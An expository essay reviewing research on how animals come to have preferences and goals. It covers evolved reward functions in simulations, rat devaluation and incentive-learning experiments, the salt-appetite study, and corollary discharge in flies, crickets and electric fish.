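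Adding works only if the needs don't interact. If an animal were too thirsty to swallow, seeds would be worth nothing to it however hungry it was, and it would need extra entries for such cases. Sterelny's drives would also need far fewer entries than any method in the table. Ordering the 4 needs and ranking the 10 foods for each takes only 44 entries, plus some rule for when a need becomes pressing. The extra 76 entries are worth having only if the animal often gains by trading one need off against another.

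### Information that no ancestor had

Economists usually assume that people have *utility functions*, which assign a number to each outcome according to how much a person prefers it. The economist Arthur Robson asked why natural selection would have produced them. In *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, Robson and Robalino (2025) compare selection to the owner of a firm and the animal to its manager. The manager knows more about daily operations, so the owner does better to set the right incentives than to dictate every decision.

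In their foraging model, an animal divides its time among foods and chooses a place to look for each. If it spends a share $\pi_i$ of its time on food $i$, and finds that food at rate $p_i$ in the best place, its offspring arrive at the rate

$$\lambda(\pi_1 p_1,\ \pi_2 p_2,\ \dots)$$

The way fertility depends on diet, $\lambda$, may stay the same for thousands of generations, but the rates $p_i$ may change every season, too fast for selection to fit behaviour to them. Selection solves this by building in $\lambda$ as the animal's utility function and leaving the animal to learn the rates.

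Suppose an animal needs roots and nuts in equal amounts, so its fertility depends on whichever it has less of. In an hour it can find either 4 roots or 1 nut. It should then spend a fifth of its time on roots and four fifths on nuts, which gives it 0.8 of each per hour. If the rates swap, an animal with the old timetable built in gets only 0.2 roots per hour. An animal with the right utility function swaps its timetable too and still gets 0.8 of each.

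But if offspring are what matters to selection, why would an animal care about food at all, and not simply about offspring? Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, point to the long ancestral record that food is good, which no individual could assemble alone. Robson and Robalino give a numerical example. Option A produces one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, and option B has these probabilities the other way round. An animal that tries each once, commits to whichever did better and tosses a coin after a tie will settle on A with probability

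$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

An animal with an inborn preference for A always chooses it. If we ignore the offspring from the trials, this animal averages 5/3 offspring, while the animal that experiments averages 14/9. The difference is about 7% per generation, so after ten generations the lineage with the preference would be about twice as large as the other.

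This explains well why animals would want intermediate things, but it is less clear that it requires them to *represent* what they want. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, shows that a simple rule of thumb with the right utility function can lead to the best choices without any beliefs about probabilities, and that any rule that works under all conditions must act as if it had that same utility function. But a rule can meet this "as if" condition whatever produces its choices. Robson and Robalino do think that brains contain utilities as measurable activity that drives choice, but they base this on neuroscience rather than the foraging model.

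### Why utility isn't fitness

Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, argues that utility can be treated as an animal's internal estimate of its *fitness* (roughly, its expected number of offspring) only under certain conditions. Fitness and utility must rank the options in the same way. They often won't in a species with culture, because people can come to prefer whatever is popular or entertaining even when it harms them. It must also make no difference that selection improves existing traits in small steps. Selection can get stuck at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, whereas an ideal chooser takes the best option available.

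Schulz's main caution is that we can't compare utility before and after a change in preferences the way we can compare fitness before and after other changes. Prairie dogs deal with swings in temperature by digging tunnels, and a biologist can compare their fitness with and without the tunnels because both are measured in offspring. But if someone who wants a new car talks herself into preferring the old one, we can't say that her utility has gone up. In standard economic theory, utility numbers only represent her preferences at one time, so we could multiply all the later ones by 100 and they would still represent the same preferences.

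Schulz accepts that such comparisons could make sense if the numbers stood for a physiological quantity, such as how much reward a person expects. Brains may well have such a quantity. But Spurrett notes that neurons tend to code magnitudes relative to a shifting baseline, so the same level of activity might stand for different amounts of value on different days.

### Letting selection choose the reward

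Computer simulations can test which rewards an animal ought to inherit. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, populated an artificial world with organisms and gave them no feedback except natural selection. Populations that both evolved and learned survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations that did only one. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, note that these organisms evolved a *secondary* reward function, the sort of evaluation that animals usually have to learn.

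Singh and colleagues wanted to know which *primary* rewards, the ones fixed from birth, would serve a learner best. They define the best reward function for a given learner as

$$r^* = \arg\max_r\ \mathbb{E}\,[F(h)]$$

where $h$ is the history of a lifetime spent learning from reward $r$, $F(h)$ is the fitness of that history, and the average covers all the environments that the learner might be born into. The learner receives only the reward and never the fitness score.

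In one experiment, a Q-learner lived for 75,000 steps in a small grid of four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. The locations varied from one lifetime to the next. Eating kept hunger away for a single step, and each step without hunger added 1 to fitness. Water added nothing, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and this one did best:

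| Agent's state | Fitness per step | Best reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

While the agent is hungry, which is nearly always, this reward penalises thirst, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone did the same. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, and 0.04 was about right. When the reward for not being thirsty was too large, the agents drank so much that they didn't eat often enough.

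With unlimited time, a Q-learner could learn that drinking leads to eating. But it has only one lifetime, and an inborn dislike of thirst presumably reduces how much it has to learn.

The other experiment had two boxes. A closed box normally held food, which escaped unless the agent opened the box and ate at once. In one version, however, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalised a hungry agent less when a box was half open, so agents learned to open boxes long before this could get them food. They were ready to eat when the food arrived, while agents with rewards based only on fitness had to start learning then. An observer who saw only the first half of a box-opening agent's life might say that it was curious or playing.

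These experiments show which rewards work best, but not that evolution would produce them. Singh and colleagues scored every candidate on a list, with no inheritance or mutation. Schulz's point about small steps also applies here, because only a narrow range of thirst penalties was better than none. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a more lifelike design, in which no central program picks the winners. Agents inherit mutated copies of their parents' reward functions, learn using those functions, reproduce, and die of hunger or old age.

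The results bear on what goals an organism is likely to have. Robson's animal cares about food rather than offspring because it has too few offspring to learn from, and the simulated agent dislikes thirst because it has too little time to learn. So a gap between what an animal wants and what selection favoured can be the best arrangement even in the environment where the reward evolved. The simulated agents were model-free, so they represented values but not outcomes. A planner with the same reward would represent relief from thirst as worth having for its own sake, and would not need to represent fitness.

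### From an advantage to a history

All of these arguments show that preferences would help an organism under certain conditions. The organism must have parts with more than one use and live where simple cues aren't enough, the benefits must outweigh the drawbacks, and selection must be able to produce the design from what already exists. Spurrett says this doesn't show how preferences arose, or whether they evolved once or many times. The claim that preferences came before beliefs is also only about what could have happened. In its favour, sea slugs can learn from reward, but researchers have found no sign that they act on stored information about things that aren't present. However, preferences and beliefs could also have developed together, from states that both describe the world and direct action.

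There is direct evidence that some animals have preferences in Spurrett's sense. Many animals can learn from reward, including bees, cockroaches, crabs, and octopuses and their relatives. In experiments that Spurrett describes, monkeys chose between targets by looking at them and received juice. Before each choice, activity in the part of the brain's map corresponding to a target varied with how much juice the monkey could expect from looking there. Later work found that neurons that control eye movements also reflect the value of social rewards. We would expect this if the brain valued different rewards on a common scale, but it also means that such a neuron's activity doesn't by itself show whether the monkey is seeking juice or a social reward.

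## Whether animals must learn what their goals are worth

Psychologists find out what a rat is trying to get by changing one fact about what an action leads to and seeing whether the rat's behaviour changes to match. Their results suggest that a rat can represent the outcome it is working for and still be wrong about what that outcome is worth to it.

### Two tests of a goal-directed action

If a rat presses a lever to get food, its pressing should depend on whether pressing brings the food and on whether the food is worth having.

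An experimenter can test the first by giving away free food. Suppose that a rat gets a pellet in 10% of the seconds in which it presses and in none of the others. The experimenter then makes pellets arrive in 10% of the other seconds too. Food still follows presses as often as before, but the difference

$$P(\text{pellet}\mid\text{press}) - P(\text{pellet}\mid\text{no press})$$

has dropped from 0.1 to 0, and a rat that registers what its presses cause should slow down. This test isn't decisive by itself. The rat needs some experience of the new arrangement, and a learner with stored values could use the same experience to find out that pressing is no better than doing nothing.

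The second test, *outcome devaluation*, avoids this problem. It is the procedure with the spoiled pellets, and the experimenter delivers no food once the rat is back at the lever. If spoiled pellets still arrived, even a rat that pressed out of habit would learn to stop, because each press would have a bad result. When nothing arrives, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is now bad. All rats eventually slow down if pressing brings nothing, so experimenters compare them with a control group.

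Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The rats also received another food whether or not they pressed. One group then ate the sucrose pellets and became ill from lithium chloride injections, until they developed an aversion to the pellets. The control group developed an equally strong aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again but received no food, the first group pressed less than the control group. Illness alone can't explain this, since both groups had been ill, and a stored value for pressing would have been the same in both. The rats must have linked pressing to the sucrose pellets specifically.

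### When practice produces a habit

Rats don't always pass the second test. *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (Killcross and Coutureau, 2003) describes the standard finding that rats adjust to a change in a reward's value after limited training but not after extended training. Rats with damage to one part of the prefrontal cortex failed to adjust even after limited training.

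Dickinson argued in 1985 that what matters is whether a rat experiences a connection between how much it presses and how much it gets, not how much it has practiced. Once the rat settles into pressing at a steady rate, it no longer experiences that connection, because it never finds out what happens when it presses less.

Some schedules of reward offer little connection in the first place. Suppose that one press in 20 pays, at random. A rat that speeds up from 20 to 40 presses a minute doubles its income from 60 pellets an hour to 120. Now suppose that a pellet instead becomes available after a minute on average, and the next press collects it. A rat that makes $r$ presses a minute then earns about

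$$\frac{60}{1 + 1/r}$$

pellets an hour, which is 57 at 20 presses a minute and 58.5 at 40. Dickinson reported that a weak connection between pressing and reward favours habits even when training is short.

Later results are more mixed. Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained rats on the second kind of schedule for 2, 8 or 16 days. Only those trained for 8 days adjusted to devaluation, so pressing was habit-like both early and late in training. But in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, even after at least 100 training sessions, rats still pressed less for alcohol if they had just had some, although individuals varied. Those rats were on the first kind of schedule, so Dickinson's account could explain why most of them didn't form a habit.

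The evidence that practice alone produces habits is weaker in people. In an experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, people pressed keys to earn two snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterwards, while those with three days carried on as before. But *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit and colleagues, 2018) reported five failures to induce habits by extra training, including attempts to repeat this experiment. Two other teams failed to repeat it too. They found that most of their participants hadn't adjusted their pressing at all, and suggested that the task might produce habits within a single day.

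In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected instead that many of these participants still wanted the snack, because people who know they won't have to eat it straight away may want to take it home. Their new experiment therefore used money, so that the devalued outcome meant losing money. Of the 107 people in the analysis, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. The extra training made no difference, and most people adjusted to the change in value. Habit-like pressing was more common among people who had misunderstood the change. When the researchers reanalysed the two earlier teams' data, they again found more habit-like pressing where the devaluation had worked less well.

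This affects how we should interpret the test in animals. A rat that keeps pressing may be acting out of habit, or it may be pursuing food it still takes to be good.

### Tasting the sucrose again

In 1991, Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson found evidence that rats must learn through experience that a reward has lost its value. They trained thirsty rats to press a lever for sucrose solution in a single session, then made some of them ill immediately afterwards and others only after a delay. They wanted to know whether one illness would reduce pressing before the rats tasted the sucrose again. It should do so if the sucrose simply becomes a signal for illness. But the illness might instead leave an association that has no effect until the rat next tastes the sucrose and finds it disgusting. The rat would then need that second taste to learn that the sucrose was no longer worth working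 for.

Only the rats that had tasted the sucrose again pressed less. Balleine and Dickinson call this process *incentive learning*: an animal learns what an outcome is worth in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state. Dickinson has described a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he got close to the stalls, and he gagged when he put some watermelon in his mouth.

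Re-tasting makes it possible to distinguish a habit from an out-of-date value, provided that it happens away from the lever and the final test delivers nothing:

| What controls the pressing | After illness alone | After illness and re-tasting |
|---|---|---|
| A habit | Carries on | Carries on |
| A represented outcome whose worth the rat must learn | Carries on | Falls |
| A represented outcome whose worth updates at once | Falls | Falls |

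The rats in the 1991 experiment fit the middle row. They had some representation of the sucrose as the result of pressing, because otherwise tasting it elsewhere couldn't have changed how much they pressed. But until they tasted it again, they worked for it as if nothing had happened.

Changes in bodily need have similar effects. Dickinson's group trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar-water and pull a chain for food pellets, then made them thirsty and disconnected both devices. The rats favoured the lever only if they had previously drunk the sugar-water while thirsty, even though sugar-water is the better choice for any thirsty animal.

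Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, found that even an increase in the same need can require this kind of learning. Their rats drank a sweet solution on several days, some while thirsty and some with plenty of water. All of them then learned to press a lever for it while they had plenty of water. The final test compared four groups of seven rats, and at first the lever delivered nothing. Thirsty rats pressed more than rats with plenty of water only if they had drunk the solution while thirsty before. When the lever began to deliver the solution again, both thirsty groups pressed much faster than the other two. So the solution was worth more to all the thirsty rats, but those that hadn't drunk it while thirsty before the test hadn't taken that into account when deciding whether to press.

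Lopez and Paredes-Olay tested whether drinking while thirsty had simply made the rats more excitable. They let other rats try either sucrose or a starch-based drink while thirsty, and the other drink while not thirsty, then trained them to press a separate lever for each. When the rats were thirsty again, they favoured the lever for the drink they had tried while thirsty, whereas general excitement would have increased pressing on both levers.

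According to Lopez and Paredes-Olay, Balleine had found the same pattern for hunger. Rats had to learn both that a new food was worth more when they were hungry and that it was worth less when they were full. In a model-based calculation, the value of an outcome $o$ should be $V(o,m)$, where $m$ is the state of the body. These rats seem to have had the right outcome but used its value for a different bodily state.

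### The action nearest the reward

Robert Rescorla soon found evidence that animals need not taste a reward again after it has been paired with illness before they work less for it. He trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sucrose solution, and then made them ill once after one of the two rewards. The rats less often performed the action that had earned that reward, even though they had not tasted it again.

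Balleine and Dickinson's own results already contained a clue to the disagreement. In their boxes, rats pressed the lever and then pushed open a flap to reach the reward. After an illness, the rats pushed the flap less often, whether or not they had tasted the sucrose again. Rescorla's boxes had no flap, so pressing the lever or pulling the chain was the last thing a rat did before going to the food.

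Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, therefore removed the flap and deliberately made the task a sequence of two actions. Half of the thirsty rats had to press a lever and then pull a chain to get a reward, and the other half had to do the reverse. The reward was water for 15 sessions in the first experiment and 12 in the second, and then sucrose for one half-hour session. The rats were most likely to perform the second action within two seconds of the first, which showed that they had learned the order.

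In the first experiment, eight rats received lithium chloride immediately after the sucrose session, and eight received it six hours later, which was too late for them to connect it with the sucrose. The next day, with no reward available, the rats that had received it immediately performed the second action much less than the others ($F(1,14) = 11.9$). The groups didn't differ on the first action ($F < 1$). An $F$ value compares the difference between groups with the variation among rats within them, and with this many rats it has to exceed about 4.6 to pass the usual 5% threshold.

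In the second experiment, all 16 rats became ill straight after the sucrose session. The next day, with the levers and chains out of the box, eight rats received small amounts of sucrose and the other eight received water. In the test that followed, the rats that had re-tasted the sucrose performed the first action less than the others ($F(1,14) = 7.0$). Re-tasting made no difference to the second action ($F < 1$), which was already low in both groups.

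The groups were small, but the two experiments are consistent with each other and explain both Rescorla's results and the earlier ones. They also make it hard to say simply that a rat knows or doesn't know that the sucrose has gone bad, because the same rat, in the same half hour, acted on the change in one movement but not in the other.

Balleine and colleagues considered two explanations. The first is that actions further from the reward may depend on a vaguer representation of it, while illness mainly makes the animal averse to the reward's vivid features, such as a strong taste. Tasting the sucrose again would then spread the aversion to the fainter features on which those actions depend. The second is that two separate processes may be at work. In *Pavlovian* learning, an animal learns that a cue predicts an outcome, regardless of what the animal does. In *instrumental* learning, it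 learns that its own action brings the outcome. The sight of the lever or chain nearest the reward might act as a Pavlovian cue for it, and the cue's effect on the animal might weaken as soon as illness devalues the reward.

Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal directed action*, had already proposed that bodily states affect the Pavlovian process directly but affect the instrumental process only after incentive learning. Balleine and colleagues describe later findings that favour this view. A cue that predicted food made rats perform the second action in a sequence more often, but not the first. Damage to one part of the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the forebrain, removed the effect of such cues on pressing but left rats sensitive to devaluation, and damage to another part did the opposite.

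### A sudden taste for salt

The clearest case of an animal valuing something without having to learn its worth comes from *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013). Robinson and Berridge fitted 12 rats with tubes that could squirt liquid into their mouths. When a metal lever came out of one wall, along with a sound, a squirt of water about three times as salty as seawater followed. A lever in the opposite wall predicted sugar solution, and a third predicted nothing. The liquids arrived whatever the rats did. The rats soon learned to nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the wall opposite the salt lever.

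After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt shortage, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the salt lever came out with no salty water after it. On this first appearance, the rats approached it ($p = 0.038$) and grasped, sniffed and nibbled it within a few seconds ($p = 0.008$). They didn't become more interested in the other two levers. When Robinson and Berridge later gave them the salty water, the rats licked their lips and paws, as they do for pleasant tastes, and showed much less disgust than before. Several days after their salt levels had returned to normal, the rats had lost much of their interest in the lever.

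The rats had never tasted anything that could have taught them strong salt would be good. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) traces the underlying idea to Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that how strongly a cue attracts an animal depends on both the cue and the animal's current bodily state. Robinson and Berridge also found that activity in reward-related brain areas rose much more when salt-deprived rats saw the lever than it did with salt deprivation alone.

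It is less clear that these rats had a goal in the relevant sense. The lever wasn't salty and touching it had never produced salt, so nibbling it was not a sensible way to get salt. The experiment shows that the rats had some representation of the saltiness the lever predicted, and that this representation took on a new value at once, but not that they chose an action to obtain salt. Robinson and Berridge point out that in some earlier experiments, salt-deprived rats failed to take actions that would have got them salt until they had tasted it while deprived. In others, rats did press more on a lever that had been paired with salt, but such a lever is both a cue for salt and a means of getting it, so the rats may have been responding to the cue.

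### Why salt and not sugar-water?

Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from earlier work by Jun Zhang and others. In simplified form, the pull of a cue at time $t$ is

$$\tilde V(s_t) = r_t + \log \kappa + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

where $r_t$ is the value the animal has learned from past outcomes, $\kappa$ stands for the present state of the body and brain, and the last term is the discounted value of what comes later. In the state where the learning took place, $\kappa = 1$, so $\log\kappa = 0$ and the learned value stands. Suppose that the salt lever had a learned value of −2 and that nothing of value comes later. If salt shortage raises $\log\kappa$ to 5, the lever now has a value of 3.

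The same 5 would also make the sugar lever more attractive, and that didn't happen. The brain must therefore apply the change only to cues for salt, which it can't do if it has stored only a number. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the rats had learned *what* the lever predicted, and not merely how bad it was. They accept that the formula describes the reversal without explaining how the brain computes it. Part of the mechanism may be inborn, because animals without a neocortex (the outer part of the brain, which is heavily involved in planning) can still revalue a cue for salt. By contrast, *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making*, a study of incentive learning in mice, reports that a region of cortex helps update the value of sucrose when the animals become hungrier.

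Several hypotheses could explain why the rats in the lever-pressing experiments needed to taste the outcome again. Dayan and Berridge suggest that the representation of an outcome may become less specific with long training. A rat that now works for "something tasty" rather than this particular sucrose won't stop when it learns that this sucrose is bad. That could explain the morning search for watermelon, but it fits less well with rats that had only one session with sucrose.

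Nathaniel Daw and colleagues suggested in 2005 that the rat's model of the world does contain the new value, but that the rat is less certain of this value because its own state is new. The habit, which is more certain, therefore controls the rat's pressing until re-tasting removes the uncertainty. If this is right, the rat has a fairly accurate estimate of what the sucrose is worth, but that estimate isn't controlling its pressing. One problem is that a single session seems too short to form a strong habit, although the rats in the 2005 sequence experiments had practised the same actions for water.

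The researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed a hypothesis that covers both the salt and the sugar-water results, in which the brain makes two kinds of learned prediction. One is a general estimate of how good a plan is, trained on past outcomes. A rat that has never drunk sugar-water while thirsty has no experience that could train this estimate to rate the combination highly. The other is a set of many narrow predictions of bodily events, such as salt reaching the tongue. Inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem receive these predictions and respond according to the body's present needs. So when a salt-deprived rat's brain predicts salt, an inborn circuit can respond favourably even though the rat has never enjoyed strong salt.

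This hypothesis explains the difference only if the narrow predictions fade quickly with delay and distraction, while the general estimate extends further into the future. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for a few seconds and the squirt came as soon as the lever retracted. A rat pressing for sugar-water still had to walk to the dish and open a flap. The hypothesis also fits the two-action sequence, where the action just before the reward changed immediately and the earlier one didn't.

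Byrnes already knew these results when he formed the hypothesis, so it would be more convincing if it also predicted new ones. It implies, for example, that salt-deprived rats should find the lever less attractive if several seconds and some distraction separated it from the salty water. Alternatively, a dedicated mechanism for salt may have evolved because a shortage can be fatal. That may well be part of the explanation, but it can't account for why one action for sucrose needed re-tasting and the other didn't.

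### Inborn and learned worth

On any of these explanations, an outcome's worth to a rat is partly inborn and partly tuned by experience. The rats in the salt experiment had to learn which lever predicted salt, but not that salt is good for an animal that lacks it. In the lever-pressing experiments, the rats had to learn how much a particular drink was worth when they were thirsty, although they must have been born with a tendency to enjoy drinking in that state. This division makes some sense, since every generation needs salt, but no ancestor could have known what a particular lever would predict.

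The explanations other than Daw's suggestion also allow a rat to pursue an outcome while misrepresenting its current worth. A rat that presses for spoiled sucrose until it tastes the sucrose again isn't simply repeating a movement, because its pressing depends on what it takes the sucrose to be like. On an evidential view of reward, the new taste is evidence that corrects the rat's estimate of the sucrose's worth. So a rat that keeps pressing after an outcome has lost its value may still represent that outcome as its goal.

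### Awareness of having a goal

These tests concern only the first of the three senses of representing a purpose. A rat can pass the devaluation test without representing that *it wants* sucrose.

Berridge puts quotation marks around "wanting" to distinguish the motivational process from the conscious feeling, since the two often occur together but may need to be treated separately. Anselme and Robinson (2015), in *“Wanting,” “Liking,” and Their Relation to Consciousness*, likewise question whether goal-directed behaviour implies conscious control. Verschure and colleagues compare explaining goal-directed behaviour to explaining consciousness, because in both cases an observer has to infer what the animal's point of view is like.

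Re-tasting doesn't show whether a rat notices that its own wants have changed. Dickinson could say that he had wanted watermelon and was surprised that he no longer did. A rat that presses less after tasting the sucrose again may have noticed something similar about itself, or it may only value sucrose less, and it would press the same amount in either case.

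## How a system comes to register its own actions

A rat that represents the sucrose it works for would still need a separate signal to tell its own lever presses from those made by a hidden motor. Biologists have studied such signals since 1950, mostly by asking why animals don't react to their own movements as if their surroundings had moved.

### Subtracting one's own effects

When a fly turns left, the image of its surroundings sweeps right across its eyes. The same thing happens when the fly sits still and its surroundings move right. Sensory input caused by an animal's own action is called *reafference*, and input with an outside cause is called *exafference*. The receptors in the eye respond to both in the same way.

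Flies have a reflex that steadies their view. If the surroundings drift right, the fly turns right to follow them. If this reflex also responded to reafference, the sensory input caused by the fly's own movement, every voluntary left turn would set off a turn back to the right. To find out why it doesn't, the German researchers Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt rotated a blowfly's head by 180 degrees, which reversed the direction in which images moved across its eyes (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020, *A History of Corollary Discharge*). Once this fly began to turn, in either direction, it kept circling.

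This rules out the simplest explanation, which is that the reflex switches off during voluntary movement. If it did, the fly with the rotated head would have turned normally. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed instead that the brain sends a copy of the turning command to its visual centre, which subtracts the image motion that the turn should produce. The reflex then responds to whatever is left. If rightward image motion counts as +1, the cases work out like this:

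| Situation | Image motion | Predicted from the command | What is left | Reflex |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Surroundings move right, fly still | +1 | 0 | +1 | Turn right |
| Normal fly turns left | +1 | +1 | 0 | None |
| Fly with rotated head turns left | −1 | +1 | −2 | Turn further left |

In the same year, the American neuropsychologist Roger Sperry rotated one eye of a fish, covered the other eye and saw similar circling. The circling stopped when he removed the part of the brain that received input from the rotated eye, but not when he removed other parts. Sperry called the internal signal a *corollary discharge*. Some biologists use "efference copy" only for a signal that subtracts a prediction, and "corollary discharge" for any copy of a command that affects sensing.

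Other effects can easily be mistaken for a corollary discharge. Some visual neurons in crayfish stop responding while the animal moves its eyes, but they also stop when an experimenter moves the eyes. There is then no command to copy, so feedback from the movement must be responsible. Experimenters therefore often paralyse the muscles or cut the nerves, so that the brain still issues the command but nothing moves. If sensing still changes, the command must have caused the change.

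### Sensing by moving

Von Holst and Mittelstaedt treated reafference as a nuisance that the brain has to remove. In *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021) argue that it was also useful, and that much of the sensing in early animals responded to the animals' own actions. They distinguish two kinds. *Translocational* reafference comes from moving relative to something outside the body, such as water, light or the pull of gravity. *Deformational* reafference comes from changing the body's shape, as when a muscle contracts and a nearby sensor stretches. Actively touching something involves both.

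A sponge has no nervous system, but it pumps water through its body to feed. Cells near the outlet probably sense this current. If something clogs the canals and the flow drops, the sponge contracts and expels the waste, a movement biologists call a sneeze. The sponge is monitoring an effect of its own activity without needing to mark the current as its own.

Many jellyfish have small gravity sensors around the edge of the bell, each containing a grain that shifts when the animal tilts. Both swimming and waves tilt the animal. Jékely and colleagues point out that a jellyfish can right itself without distinguishing between these causes, since the same correction works for both.

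Corollary discharge is widespread among *bilaterians*, the group of animals with a left and a right side, which includes worms, insects and vertebrates. Nobody has found it in any other animal. One possible reason is that a jellyfish does so few things that its nervous system can allow for the effects of swimming without a signal that it is swimming. Researchers may also have missed the signal. If so, Jékely and colleagues would look for it near the more advanced sense organs of swimming jellyfish.

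The claim that early sensing was largely reafferent seems likely to be true, partly because it is a weak claim. Anything that moves and senses will affect its own senses. Even *E. coli* detects a chemical gradient by swimming through it. The historical evidence is indirect, since living sponges and jellyfish have been evolving for as long as we have and may differ from early animals. But an animal can depend heavily on the effects of its own actions without registering that it caused them.

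A system can separate the effects of its own actions from outside effects without registering the difference. The larva of the marine worm *Platynereis* has flow sensors at the very front of its head, where its own swimming barely moves the water. The sensors should therefore respond mainly to currents from elsewhere. This arrangement serves part of the function of a corollary discharge, but it involves no representation, because no internal state could be wrong about what caused the flow.

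### Why a prediction might need tuning

The fly with the rotated head suggests an argument that a representation of one's own agency can't be fixed in advance. Let $a$ be the size of a movement, $k$ the sensory effect of each unit of movement and $e$ whatever the outside world contributes. If the animal predicts an effect of $\hat k$ per unit, then after subtraction it is left with

$$r = (ka + e) - \hat k a = (k - \hat k)\,a + e$$

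When $\hat k = k$, only the outside contribution remains. But $k$ changes with the animal's body and surroundings, as when limbs grow, muscles tire, or the animal moves from still water into a current. If $k$ rises from 1 to 1.5 while $\hat k$ stays at 1, every movement of size 1 leaves a remainder of 0.5, which the animal will treat as something that happened to it. The animal has to adjust $\hat k$ from experience to keep attributing effects correctly.

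To predict what it will sense as it moves, an animal may have to account for more than its motor commands. Fish sense water flow with a row of organs along each side, and a corollary discharge makes these organs less responsive while the fish swims. After a burst of swimming, a fish glides with its muscles inactive, and water still flows past it. Jékely and colleagues note that the corollary discharge can continue through the glide. Subtracting the motor command alone would fail here, because the flow the fish senses depends on how the command moves its body through the water.

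A simple learning rule can make the adjustment. After each movement, the animal changes its prediction in proportion to what was left over:

$$\hat k \leftarrow \hat k + \eta\, a\, r$$

With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.5 and movements of size 1, the leftover 0.5 falls to 0.25 after one movement and to 0.125 after two. Outside events that are independent of the movements push the prediction up and down, and their effects roughly cancel over time, at least with a small learning rate. But the prediction comes to include anything that regularly accompanies a movement, whether or not the movement caused it.

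### The singing cricket

A male field cricket sings by rubbing its wings together, which produces more than 100 decibels close to the ears on its front legs. In experiments that Fukutomi and Carlson describe, James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig recorded from the cricket's auditory neurons while it sang. The neurons received inhibition in time with the wing movements. This inhibition continued after the researchers removed one wing, which made the song silent, and after they cut the nerves so that the wings didn't move and couldn't send back any feedback. They later traced the inhibition to a single identifiable type of neuron. Activating it suppressed the auditory neurons, and silencing it removed the suppression.

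A singing cricket's wings also move the air, which should alarm the cricket, because it escapes from predators when hairs at the rear of its body detect a gust. Schöneich and Hedwig (2014), in *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons*, found that two of the neurons that carry this warning were inhibited strictly in time with the song's motor pattern, even though the crickets' song moved no air.

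These connections look largely built in, and they seem to work well. The argument for tuning doesn't apply to the cricket because it doesn't predict how loud its song will be. It only reduces its response at certain moments, which works at any loudness as long as the delay between command and sound stays about the same. The distance from a cricket's wings to the ears on its legs changes little once it is adult. The cricket also responds less to other sounds that arrive at those moments, but this loss is presumably tolerable because its song comes in short pulses and it can still respond to outside sounds while it sings.

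### The electric fish

Mormyrids, a family of African fish, produce brief electric pulses from an organ near the tail. They use the pulses to signal to each other and to sense nearby objects, which distort the electric field. They can also detect the much weaker fields that other animals produce, including the worms and insects they eat. Each task has its own receptors and pathway into the brain.

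The three pathways use the same command signal in different ways. In the communication pathway, the brain blocks responses for a few milliseconds around each of the fish's own pulses, so that only other fish's pulses get through. The cricket's solution is similar. In the pathway for sensing objects, the fish's own pulse carries the information, so the brain instead boosts responses timed to that pulse.

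Neither method would work for finding prey. Each pulse sets the prey-detecting receptors ringing for about 200 milliseconds, according to *Generalization of learned responses in the mormyrid electrosensory lobe* (Dempsey, Abbott and Sawtell, 2019). If the brain blocked the pathway for that long after every pulse, the fish would miss much of its prey. Instead, the brain has to subtract the ringing, which has a complicated shape, and leave the rest of the signal.

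Curtis Bell showed that the fish learns this shape. He paralysed a fish, which silenced its electric organ while its brain went on issuing commands for pulses, and delivered an artificial pulse after each command. Neurons in the prey-detecting pathway responded strongly at first, but their response shrank over several minutes. When Bell then stopped the artificial pulses, the same neurons responded to the command alone, which they hadn't done before, and this response was roughly the inverse of the original one. The brain had learned a "negative image" of what usually followed the command and was adding it to the input. With nothing left to cancel, the negative image gradually faded.

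In *Learning to generalize*, Longtin (2019) describes Dempsey and colleagues' result as showing that electric fish can apply what they have learned about sensory processing in some situations to others.

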